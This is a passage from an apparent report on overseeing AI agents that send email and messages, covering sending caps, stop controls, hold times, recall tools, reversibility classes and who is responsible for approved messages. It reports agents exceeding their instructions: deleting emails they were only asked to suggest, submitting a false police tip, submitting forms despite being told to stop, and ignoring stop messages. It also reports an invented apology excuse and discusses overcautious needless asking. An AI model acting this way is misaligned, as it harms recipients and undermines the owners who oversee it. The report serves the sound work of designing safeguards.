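Caps on the number of messages limit the damage when the other checks fail. A limit of 20 a day would have stopped at least 480 of the messages sent to Boyd's family and contacts. An hourly cap also helps, because a faulty agent can use up a day's allowance in a minute. A cap for each customer keeps the agent and a customer's automatic out-of-office reply from answering each other all night.

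Messages that fail a check should go into a queue for a person to review. If the gateway returned them to the agent with an error, the agent might reword them until they passed. The queue should show how long each message has waited. Otherwise, if a reply to a customer fails a check on Friday, the customer may hear nothing for a week.

Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, tested how much it helps to check an agent's messages before they leave. They work for Wajo and were testing its own assistant, Fo. They placed Fo in a simulated world of businesses and people and set traps, such as a user who says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft but hasn't approved sending it. Three base models with the same tools as Fo and a one-sentence instruction to act for the user avoided violations in 59% to 75% of the trap runs. The instructions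 and context that Fo's software adds raised that to 88%, and guardrails that check outgoing messages raised it to 94%.

Most of the improvement therefore came from the added instructions and context, so these are worth preparing carefully. But when the researchers read the violations and set aside the doubtful ones, they found five clear harms in 173 runs without the guardrails and none in 172 runs with them. With the guardrails on, the model still wrote much the same unrequested emails, such as one to a landlord the user was only complaining about, but the guardrail held them and the assistant asked the user. Where no guardrail applied, such as when accepting a meeting, Fo made commitments for its user as readily as the version without guardrails.

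### A stop control that works from a phone

Yue typed her stop messages into the same chat she used to give the agent orders. OpenClaw recognised only a short list of stop phrases. OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" in a test release numbered 24 February, the day after her post. The phrase must still be the whole message, so if an owner types "stop deleting my emails right now", OpenClaw may well pass it to the model as an ordinary message instead of stopping the agent.

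An owner also cannot count on the agent to stop itself. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a programmer's account of an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

A dependable stop control acts on the gateway. When someone presses it, the gateway cancels the agent's credential and stops releasing messages, including those the agent scheduled earlier, even if the agent keeps writing. The control should work from any phone, without a connection to the machine that runs the agent. If the gateway loses contact with the control, it should hold messages until contact returns.

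Even a perfect stop control is no use until somebody notices the problem, and a sent email is harder to get back than a deleted one. An agent that sent one message a second would send 180 in the three minutes between Yue's first question and her last order. A cap of 30 an hour would limit it to 30.

### The cost of asking too often

All these limits make an agent slower and more likely to interrupt its owner, which is the main argument for giving agents more freedom. Users' complaints seem at first to count against that argument. Mittal and colleagues gathered 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, many of them about coding, and used a model to find 6,623 descriptions of failures. In 276 of these, the agent had taken a consequential step without asking. In 81, it had asked when it should have gone ahead. The researchers then showed 73 experienced users short scenarios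 of these failures. The users rated needless asking at about 1.9 out of 5 for seriousness, among the lowest of 23 kinds of failure, and considered failing to ask both serious and hard to notice.

Reddit posts are a poor guide to how often something happens, though, because people post about disasters. Someone tired of being asked is more likely to click "Always allow" than to write a post, and then risks the agent acting when it should have asked. The models in Pochampally's test held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where the students would have acted. At those rates, the inbox tool would raise 38 to 57 needless questions a day about its 196 good drafts, which would take the reviewer between one and a quarter and two hours. Each needless approval also makes her a little less likely to look closely at the next request.

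Fo's guardrails had similar drawbacks. On tasks where the user's answer was always yes, the simulated user had to reply 0.42 times per run with Fo, compared with 0.06 to 0.19 with the base models. Fo completed 91% of these tasks, slightly below the base models' 94% to 95%. The privacy guardrail also tended to remove details that the user had asked to share, such as travel dates.

Some overreach may not be worth preventing. Zhang and colleagues describe an imaginary user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest emails to archive or delete. The agent archives and deletes some itself, all of them unimportant. They count this as a failure because she had kept the decision for herself. The students in Pochampally's study were more relaxed. In eight of the 12 scenarios where the proposed action went beyond the instruction, most of them would still have gone ahead. Both views are reasonable for a private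 mailbox, where Emily can look through the bin and decide that she doesn't mind. The stricter view suits sending better, because a message goes to someone else, who may act on it before she has seen it.

Strict limits on sending can still leave an agent a lot of freedom. If a customer asks at nine in the evening whether her parcel will arrive in the morning, a reply held for review until nine the next day comes too late to be useful. An agent restricted to a fixed list of recipients and a sending cap can reply without approval, and those limits greatly reduce the harm it can do.

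### Rules for the 200-draft inbox

Suppose the day's 200 drafts divide as follows:

| Draft | Number a day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel update that matches the courier's record and mentions no money | 120 | Goes out alone |
| Refund granted or refused | 30 | Held for the reviewer |
| Reply with order details, another promise or an accusation | 45 | Held for the reviewer |
| Condolence or personal apology | 5 | An employee writes it |

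The reviewer now reads 75 drafts instead of all 200, which at two minutes each takes two and a half hours instead of six hours and forty minutes. The agent's credential only lets it save drafts. The gateway sends the parcel updates to the address the customer wrote from. It sends at most 30 an hour, 150 a day and three a day to any one customer.

Each day the reviewer also reads ten of the parcel updates that the agent sent on its own. If about one in 170 is wrong, as estimated earlier, she will rarely find an error. But if a fault in the courier's records made one update in ten wrong, she would have a 65% chance of finding an error in one day's sample and an 88% chance over two days.

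Some events should stop the agent automatically, and people should be able to stop it too:

| Trigger | What stops | Who restarts it |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee presses the stop control | All automatic sending | The team leader |
| Sending reaches the hourly or daily cap | All automatic sending | The team leader, after reading the last ten messages |
| The agent addresses a message to anyone but the customer who wrote in | All automatic sending | Technical staff, once they know the cause |
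| The daily sample contains a wrong update | Parcel updates | The team leader, after checking that day's others |
| A customer replies that a message is wrong | That conversation | The reviewer |

Anyone on the team, including an employee in their first week, can press the stop control without giving a reason. An unnecessary stop does little harm. At 15 parcel updates an hour, a one-hour stop delays updates to about 15 customers. Restarting the agent is riskier, so fewer people can do it.

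The company can let the agent send more kinds of message without prior review as evidence accumulates. By the earlier calculation, each kind first needs nearly 600 drafts in a row in which the reviewer finds no mistake. Refund replies, one in ten of which is wrong, won't reach that number until the tool improves.

Once a month, somebody should press the stop control from a phone during a busy hour and count the messages that go out afterwards. If there are any, the company should find out how they were sent before it lets the agent send again.

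## Delaying, recalling and correcting a message

A stop control prevents an agent from sending more messages but can't recall those already sent. Even with the new limits on the 200-draft inbox, about two seriously wrong messages still reach customers each day if the reviewer catches 60% of the errors in the drafts she reads. On average, she approves 1.3 of them by mistake, and the other 0.7 are parcel updates that the agent sends without review.

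The company's options for dealing with a wrong message depend on whether the message is unreleased, delivered but unread, read, or already forwarded or acted on.

### What undo, recall and delete actually do

After the sender clicks Send, Gmail holds the message briefly, and the Undo button cancels it before it goes out. According to Levine (2023), in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*, the delay is five seconds by default, and the user can extend it to 10, 20 or 30. According to the University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail*, Gmail has no recall feature, and a poor connection can stop the undo from working. Microsoft's free Outlook.com service offers the same kind of delay, also up to 30 seconds, so both services in effect give the sender a very short veto window.

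On work and school accounts, Outlook can recall messages that have already arrived. According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, the sender's request goes to Microsoft's servers, which try to delete the original permanently from each recipient's mailbox. Outlook can then send a replacement. If a mailbox is unavailable, the servers keep trying for up to 24 hours. The sender gets a report listing the result for each recipient. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) put the average success rate above 90%, compared with 40% for the older version, which needed the recipient to have Outlook open. Part of the evidence came from Microsoft's own employees, who all work inside one organisation.

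Recall long worked only within a single organisation. In August 2026, Microsoft began extending it to other organisations that use Microsoft 365. The receiving organisation has to turn the feature on and list the outside organisations whose recalls it accepts, according to Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026). The feature is off by default, so most attempts will probably fail for now. A sender cannot recall a message sent to a Gmail or Proton address, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) notes. Most of the kettle company's customers use addresses like those, so Outlook's recall is close to useless for its inbox.

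Microsoft's pages conflict on whether recall works on messages the recipient has already read. *Recall or replace a sent email* says that it works only on unread messages. The technical guide says that it also deletes read messages unless an administrator has turned this off, and that the notice in Outlook saying otherwise is out of date. An organisation that plans to rely on recall should test it on a read message sent between two of its own accounts.

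Chat apps let people delete messages from both ends of a conversation. Apple's *Unsend or edit a message on Mac*, Signal's *Delete for everyone* and Which?'s *WhatsApp tips and tricks* give quite different limits:

| Tool | Time limit | What the recipient may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail undo | 5 to 30 seconds | Nothing, because the message never left |
| Outlook recall | 365 days, unless an administrator changes it | Copies forwarded by hand |
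| iMessage unsend | 2 minutes | A note that the sender took a message back; on older devices, the message itself |
| Signal delete | 24 hours | Replies that quote the message |
| WhatsApp delete | 2 days | A note saying "This message was deleted" |

Signal describes its deletion as a "best effort" across all the devices that received the message. None of these tools can delete a screenshot or make a recipient forget what they read.

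### How long to hold a message

A company can build its own hold into the gateway that sends its mail, and it need not stop at 30 seconds. The right length depends on how quickly people notice mistakes. Suppose that somebody at the company notices half of all errors within ten minutes of the click, and that any error still unnoticed is equally likely to come to light in each following minute. The share noticed within *t* minutes is then

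1 − 0.5^(*t*/10)

| Hold | Errors caught before release |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.6% |
| 30 seconds | 3% |
| 2 minutes | 13% |
| 10 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 88% |
| 1 hour | 98% |

On these figures, Gmail's longest hold is nearly useless. It does better in practice because the rate isn't constant for every kind of mistake. People often remember a missing attachment as soon as they click, so a few seconds are enough to catch it. But nobody notices the error in refunding the 40-day-old kettle until they look at the purchase date.

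The 98% is also too high because it depends on somebody eventually noticing every error. If nobody at the company would ever notice three in ten errors, a one-hour hold catches about 69%. The customer might immediately spot some of the remaining errors, but she can't see the message until the hold ends.

Holding a message gives the company time to catch errors, but it also costs customer goodwill. About 4% of refund replies are still wrong after review, and at $40 per error the expected loss is $1.60 per reply. Holding a reply for the first minute catches nearly 7% of these errors, which saves about 11 cents. The saving from each extra minute halves every ten minutes, because fewer unnoticed errors remain. If each minute of waiting costs one cent in goodwill, the best hold is about 35 minutes, and if it costs five cents, the best hold is about 11 minutes. About one parcel update in 170 is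 wrong. If each wrong update costs $5, holding one for the first minute saves only a fifth of a cent, so the company should send parcel updates straight away.

A gateway that holds every message for the same time would delay urgent and routine replies equally. A customer who has waited six hours for an answer about a refund will hardly notice another half hour, but someone who has just written that her kettle gave her an electric shock should get an answer at once.

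### Sending a few first

A single error can reach many customers. Suppose the company's AI tool writes an email to 5,000 customers about a new returns rule and gives the wrong deadline. A hold helps only if an employee spots the mistake. The company could instead send the email to 50 customers first, wait an hour and read the replies. If one recipient in 20 writes back to question the deadline, the company has a 92% chance of hearing from at least one of the 50. With a first batch of 20, the chance is 64%.

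Sending to 50 people first draws on what recipients know and the company's staff may not, but those 50 get the wrong deadline. The company can spare some of them by sending to its own employees first. It should also choose the 50 from across the list, since the first 50 in alphabetical order might all have the same kind of account.

A small batch is unlikely to reveal rare faults. If the tool puts the wrong name in one email in 100, a batch of 50 contains such an email only about 40% of the time, and the chance that somebody complains about it is under 3%. Software that compares each name with the customer record would be far better at catching these errors.

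A change to the tool can cause the same fault in every customer reply, even though the replies are sent individually. When the provider replaces the model, the company could hold the first 50 parcel updates for the reviewer, then let the agent send on its own again.

### Why deleting a message doesn't undo it

Engineers who build agents have tried to sort actions by whether anyone can reverse them. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published in November, propose five classes:

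| Class | What recovery takes | Default rule for an agent | Example from the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act alone | Reading an order |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen changed | Act, then notify | Editing a private draft |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that leaves an acceptable result | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Booking a courier who charges a small cancellation fee |
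| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or effort without a known limit | Ask each time | Locking a customer out of her account |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recovers it | Never act alone | Sending a customer another customer's address |

The inbox examples are illustrations, and the rest comes from Waghmare and Sufi's paper. They count an action as fully restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever took the action can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the change. An email to a customer fails the third condition on delivery, so they put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4 even if the sender can delete the stored message. Deletion doesn't undo the harm, because the harm came from what the customer learned. For the same reason, they don't let a company lower the class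 of a disclosure by keeping a backup.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) is less strict. It uses a similar scheme with four classes, but gives a sent email as an example of a compensable action, with a correction as the compensation. Both views are right about some emails. If a parcel update says Tuesday and the parcel will come on Wednesday, a correction on Monday leaves the customer about where she would have been without the error. But if an email discloses someone's address to a stranger, a correction can't undo the disclosure. It is therefore more useful to classify messages by their content than by the channel used to send them.

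An R4 action isn't necessarily dangerous. A message with the wrong delivery day is as impossible to unsend as one that leaks a medical record, and Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes don't replace a judgement of how severe an action is. They also allow a person to explicitly authorise an R4 action. A standing rule that lets the agent send parcel updates is perhaps a loose form of this authorisation, justified by the low stakes.

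The scheme has a gap when an action changes a record and the change triggers a notification, because the class depends on whether the record can be restored. For example, an agent could cancel an order, which the company can reinstate, while the shop's software automatically emails the customer that her order is cancelled. The cancellation might be classed as easy to reverse even though she has already been told. It is safer to treat every automatic notice as a separate message. The labels also depend on judgement. When Sufi, with AI assistance, rated 148 tools from their registry, only 75 ratings matched the draft labels, and most of the rest were higher. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen the result.

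Restoring an earlier state can also cause new damage. In one of the paper's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later edits in all eight trials where there were any. Similarly, if a company deletes a message after a customer has answered it, the reply remains without the message it refers to, and an employee who reads the conversation later may misunderstand it.

### Undoing damage and confining it

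*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that runs the actions a language model proposes and lets a person check the results afterwards. If an action can be reversed, the person can undo it, for example by deleting a Slack message. For actions that can't be reversed, such as an email sent some time ago, the paper proposes limiting the possible damage, for instance by letting the model read email but not send it. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the model access to her bank account.

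Waghmare and Sufi would accept deletion as an undo for that Slack message only if no outsider had seen it. GoEx's undo also depends on having the right action to reverse the original one. If the developer hasn't supplied that action, the language model proposes it, and the system records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new action. One such error is tolerable with a test file, but one wrong deletion in a customer's conversation could remove the message she most needs.

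They compare checking results to tasting a cake instead of reading the recipe, but concede that an audit report may call for checking the process instead. A message is more like an audit report, because the customer is the first person to read it.

Confinement, including the gateway's fixed recipients and sending caps, is therefore the main way to limit damage in an inbox. How much it helps depends on how fast people notice trouble. If a fault makes every parcel update wrong and the agent sends 30 an hour, five wrong updates go out in the ten minutes before there is an even chance that somebody has noticed. If nobody notices until the next morning, only the daily cap of 150 limits the damage.

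### A false tip that nobody noticed

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page described no suspect and that Claude left the optional name and contact fields blank.

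Anthropic had asked Claude to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions barred Claude from logging in, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. The police received a false statement, although Claude seemed, according to Anthropic's reading of the transcript, to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

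Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and on October 7 told the police, who hadn't known about it. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that officers then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Officials didn't explain why the site had treated it as spam. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

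The impact was small because a spam filter happened to stop the tip. A phone call on July 19 would have withdrawn it, but nobody knew there was anything to withdraw. With no one watching, an hour's hold would only have delayed the tip until 12:27. The calculation above assumed that people notice half of errors within ten minutes. When an agent works overnight on random websites, its errors go unnoticed until somebody reads what it did.

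Detection could have been simple here, because an agent that should submit few forms or none needs only a program that lists each submission and a person who reads the list every morning. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) reports that Anthropic ended the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which limits the damage they can do even when nobody is monitoring them.

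Search Engine Journal reports that in a separate evaluation, the same model was supposed to stop before the final submission but submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. People make that mistake too, and a short hold after the click helps a person who sees "Sent" and realises what has happened. It doesn't help a model that has already gone on to its next step.

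### When the sender can't correct the message

In the cases so far, the company could write to the customer again, but sometimes the wrong version of a message comes from another company's software. In December 2024, a feature of Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI software for its phones, combined several BBC News alerts into one summary. The summary included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this, but the claim appeared on people's phones as a BBC notification.

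Apple's software had written the false sentence on each reader's phone, so the BBC had no control over it. The BBC could have withdrawn or rewritten its own alerts, but those were correct. It also couldn't know which readers had seen the false sentence. It complained to Apple and published the story. In January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

In this report's terms, the BBC was the sender of the alerts, but only Apple, as provider, could change how the summaries worked, and only a phone's owner could switch them off. Other companies now face a smaller version of this problem, because mail programs also summarise messages. If a company writes that it can't refund a kettle but will repair it for $40, a summary could wrongly report a $40 refund. The company can lower the risk by stating its decision in a short first sentence. If a customer insists that she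 was promised money, an employee should ask for a screenshot before telling her she is wrong.

### Who should be able to recall a message

Senders like recall because they make mistakes, but recipients have reasons to dislike it. Everywan's *Cross-tenant recall*, a company blog post about Microsoft's new feature, explains the recipients' objection that once an administrator turns the feature on, another organisation can remove a delivered message from employees' mailboxes, even if they have read it.

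A recalled message may be evidence of a commitment, such as a price a supplier quoted or leave a manager approved. When someone recalls a message within an organisation, Outlook doesn't notify the recipient by default. According to Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024), silent deletion puzzled some recipients, so administrators can now turn notifications on. Recalled messages turn up in a legal search of a mailbox only if the mailbox was already under a hold that preserves its contents. They don't appear in the mailbox's audit log.

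In 2023, Microsoft refused to allow recall across organisations, citing "privacy and legal reasons". It now lets the receiving organisation decide, which seems right, although an administrator makes the decision rather than the employee who loses the email. A company can't recall a message sent to a customer's personal email address, which is inconvenient when the message contains another customer's address but good when it contains a promise the customer may want to rely on.

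A sender should be able to quickly delete a message that discloses something the recipient was never meant to have, because she rarely needs to keep it and fast deletion protects a third person. If a message makes a promise, states a price or gives advice, the sender should correct it and leave the original in place, because the recipient may need to prove what she read. Apple's iMessage comes close to this. A sender can edit a message up to five times within 15 minutes, and both people can open the earlier versions. Even when deletion is justified, the recipient should get a notice that the sender removed something and why, and the company should keep a sealed copy that it can produce in a dispute.

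Within the company, fewer people should have the power to recall than the power to stop. An unnecessary recall destroys something, unlike an unnecessary stop, so it makes sense to require the team leader's approval, with a second person available when the leader is away. The agent itself shouldn't have the power, because by deleting its own messages it could remove the traces of its mistakes, with or without any intent to. Muse's apology to Usman, which included an invented excuse, shows the risk of letting an agent handle its own mistakes.

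### The steps of a correction

Most wrong messages can't be recalled, so the usual remedy is a second message. For example, the reviewer might discover on Thursday that she approved the $40 kettle refund on Wednesday.

1. **Stop the same error from spreading.** She pauses other refund replies and checks whether the tool has made the same mistake with other customers. If a fault in the tool caused it, there are probably more.

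2. **Work out who could be harmed, and how soon.** The customer may be about to buy a new kettle. If the wrong message concerned safety or medicine, or gave out someone's address, the company should telephone and not wait for an email to be read.

3. **Delete the message if that would still help.** With a refund promise it wouldn't, and the customer is entitled to her copy. For a misdirected message, the company tries to recall it, asks the recipient to delete it and not to pass it on, and tells the person whose information it disclosed.

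4. **Decide what the company will honour.** It could simply pay the $40, which may cost less than the argument. If it doesn't, it should at least cover what the customer spent because she believed the message. Whether the law lets a company withdraw a promise made by mistake is a separate matter from whether it ought to.

5. **Have a person write the correction.** It should go through the same channel, as a reply to the original message, with "Correction" in the subject line. The first sentence gives the right information, and the next says what was wrong. For example: "We can't refund your kettle under our returns policy, although we told you yesterday that we would. You bought it 40 days ago and we accept returns for 30. If you have already ordered a new one because of our email, send us the receipt and we will pay the $40 after all. I'm sorry for the mistake." A named employee signs it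 and gives a direct way to answer. If the company blames the AI tool, it should also say that an employee approved the reply.

6. **Check that it arrived.** A correction can land in a spam folder as easily as any other email. If the customer doesn't answer and the money or the risk is large, somebody should call her. Anyone to whom the company itself passed the wrong message, such as the warehouse or a courier, needs the correction too.

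7. **Keep both messages and find out how the error got through.** The reviewer notes when the company sent the wrong reply, when she noticed and how. After a few months, those times will show how long a hold the company really needs, and it can replace the guess of ten minutes with its own figure. The wrong draft, with the customer's details changed, can go into the set of planted errors for the next test.

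## When approving a message makes a person morally responsible for it

The company can correct the kettle reply without deciding who was to blame for it. The log has the reviewer's name beside the approval, which makes her the obvious person to blame. Whether she deserves it depends on what she was able to do and find out before she clicked Send.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of "responsible", adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. The reviewer is causally responsible if her click helped bring the message about. Her role responsibilities are the duties of her job, such as checking refunds. She is legally liable if the law can penalise her under its own rules. She is morally responsible if the act was hers and others may fairly blame her for it. The log proves only that she clicked, which settles whether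 she was causally responsible but not whether she was responsible in the other three senses.

A person can also have to answer for something without being to blame for it. If a stranger opens a dog owner's gate at night and the dog digs up a neighbour's flowers, the owner has done nothing wrong but still owes the neighbour an explanation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of duty strict moral answerability. Its main example is a researcher who lets an AI agent run her professional correspondence. Even if she was not at fault, she has to answer for what the agent sends because she had the chance to take precautions beforehand.

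### Does a rubber stamp excuse the approver?

The case for excusing her runs as follows:

1. A person is fully responsible for a message only if she controlled whether it went out and had the means of knowing what was wrong with it.
2. A person who approves fluent drafts in a hurry lacks control, the means of knowing, or both.
3. She is therefore not fully responsible for the messages she approves.

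The idea that responsibility requires control and knowledge is old. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, holds that a person is responsible only if she knows the relevant facts, can decide freely and has suitable alternatives to choose from. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, and the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician.

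People are often responsible for harm they didn't know about. A driver who never looks at the road doesn't know there is a cyclist ahead, but is still responsible for hitting him. So it matters whether the approver could have known. Ignorance is a poor excuse for a reviewer who had two minutes and a link to the order record but never opened it. Responsibility also comes in degrees. A reviewer with 30 seconds may have had no chance of spotting the purchase date, but she could have noticed that the reply addressed the customer by the wrong name.

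It is less clear that a hurried approver lacks control, because she can always click Discard. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that taking part in a process is not enough for control, because a person may lack the information or the options to influence it, as when her whole job is to press a button whenever a light comes on.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how a lack of options affects people's sense of responsibility. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone that got into trouble ten times. Each time, the screen showed six actions, and an AI left six, four, two or one of them available. The researchers made the last flight crash whatever people chose. People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible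 as those with six. People could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting couldn't save the drone.

A person can feel responsible for a message without being responsible for it, and Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by adding pseudo-choices, options that change nothing. Discarding a draft is nearly a pseudo-choice if the reviewer must then spend five minutes typing a replacement while 60 other drafts wait.

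A reviewer can still find out whether a fluent draft is wrong, but the draft lacks the warning signs that would prompt her to check. How far this excuses her depends on what she had reason to believe. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people may accept an AI's output by default only where it has proved reliable, and that they must stay ready to overrule it when there is evidence of a mistake. By that standard, she can reasonably trust parcel updates, of which about one in 170 is wrong, but not refund replies, of which one in ten is wrong. If her manager has told her that the tool is almost never wrong, she is less to blame for trusting it and he is more to blame.

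Some hurried approvers therefore lack control or knowledge and others don't, and it matters a great deal who set the pace. A reviewer who has two minutes for each draft but spends ten seconds because she wants to leave early has no excuse. But in Biro's simulation, 19 of the 20 doctors sent at least one reply with an error. It would be odd to call nearly all of them careless, and anyone who knows that result and still relies on a quick human check is partly to blame.

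### The earlier choice and the signature

One reply to the argument is that the approver accepted the arrangement earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces responsibility back to an earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin and then can't blame the coin.

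Tracing works well for people who set up the tool themselves, such as a shop owner who turns on automatic replies. It works badly for an employee who took a job answering customers and was later told to approve drafts instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a thought experiment in which a captain makes a man named Jim pick one prisoner to be shot, and will otherwise shoot them all. Responsibility traces to the captain, who created the choice. A manager who leaves an employee to choose between approving unread drafts and ignoring hundreds of customers has also created a choice, though a far less terrible one.

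An employee who reviews drafts still has a duty to tell her manager if she can't read them at the pace he has set. If he then keeps the pace, most of the responsibility for what she misses is his. Van den Hoven argues for an equivalent duty for pilots, who should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. He adds that designers should make such a check possible.

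Another reply is that people who send a message in their own name vouch for it. Suppose a manager tells a secretary to write a letter turning down a claim and signs it unread, and the letter accuses the claimant of fraud. The claimant can hold the manager responsible for everything the letter says, even though the secretary wrote it, because the manager invited the claimant to rely on the letter by signing it.

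A person can vouch for a message she didn't write. According to *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026), a researcher who takes responsibility for a scientific claim that AI helped produce has to understand the essential evidence and be ready to explain, defend or reconsider the claim if challenged. She need not repeat every step. A reviewer who has looked at the purchase date and the returns rule can vouch for the kettle reply in the same sense.

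Signing an AI's message puts a person in a worse position than signing one written by a secretary. Baum and colleagues point out that managers pass on what they care about through training and conversation, and can ask a subordinate whether she sees why something matters. Nobody can rely on doing this with an AI agent. Software also can't share the blame, as a secretary can.

These replies show that somebody always has to answer to the customer, but not that the person who approved the message deserves the blame. When a reply is signed "Priya, Customer Care", the company is making the promise, and Priya shouldn't have to pay the $40 herself.

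### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Matthias argues that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but nobody had enough control over the machine to be fairly blamed for it. Ordinarily, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that doesn't. This division breaks down when a machine goes on learning after its sale, because neither of them can predict what it will do. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in a high-rise building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses an important meeting.

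In a footnote, Matthias considers closing the responsibility gap with something like an approval step, in which a human expert would verify each of the machine's outputs and take responsibility for them. He rejects the idea because his machines were meant for places with no expert, and if every machine could have one, nobody would need the machine. That objection doesn't apply to an inbox, where checking a reply takes two minutes and writing one takes five. It does apply once the company allows only a few seconds for checking, because the reviewer can then no longer verify anything. The responsibility gap returns, even though the log names a reviewer.

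Matthias also denies that statistics help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't make an error. That is true, but blame doesn't always require foreseeing the particular error. A company that knows its tool writes four seriously wrong drafts a day can foresee 1,000 a year, and it is at fault if it has no way to find them or to compensate the customers.

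Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the opposite failure, in which people blame someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to treating their actions as the whole explanation.

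Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. She also notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. A wrong email usually comes to light within days, when the approver's name is the easiest fact to find and no one has yet studied the tool.

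### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions, tracking and tracing, for people to remain in control of a machine that acts by itself. They wrote mainly about weapons but meant the account to apply more widely.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons, or the facts that bear on them, change. Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background fails this condition. It got the right answers only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them. A drafting tool that granted refunds to polite customers and refused rude ones would also fail, even if it matched the company's decisions for weeks.

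The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold her responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. An inbox could fail similarly if the provider knew that its model often misreads dates, while the customer-service manager accepted responsibility for the replies but believed that the model never misreads dates.

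Neither condition requires a person to approve each message, and a system can meet both and still be bad. For example, a company that deliberately sets its tool to refuse valid refunds has the tool under control, so the company is to blame for the refusals.

### Four cases

Suppose a clerk has to approve 300 drafts an hour, which gives her 12 seconds for each. If the drafts are 150 words long, reading an hour's worth takes just over three hours, without checking any of them against the orders. Porter and colleagues say that a role responsibility should be achievable in practice, given the person's abilities and the support she has, and should not conflict with her other duties. This one fails both tests, since she can't read carefully and keep up. Her employer can't make her responsible for the errors simply by writing "checks all replies" in her job description. She would be to blame if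 she noticed a wrong name and sent the reply anyway, or if she assured her manager that she was reading everything. The manager who set the pace is to blame for the rest. Believing that the review was working doesn't excuse him, because a simple calculation would have shown that she didn't have time to read the drafts.

A manager who switches approval off never sees the wrong message, but he is more responsible for it than the clerk is for hers, because he chose freely and had time to think. How much blame he deserves depends on how he made the choice. If he switched approval off only for parcel updates, after checking their error rate, and kept a daily sample and a stop control, he has to answer for a wrong delivery date, but it would be harsh to blame him. If he switched it off for refund replies to save $30 a day in wages, knowing that one in ten was wrong, he is to blame for the mistakes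 that follow. Robb's case is harder because he also switched approval off, by choosing "Allow Always", but didn't realise how much that allowed. Meta wrote the prompt, so the less clearly the prompt explained this, the more responsibility Meta bears.

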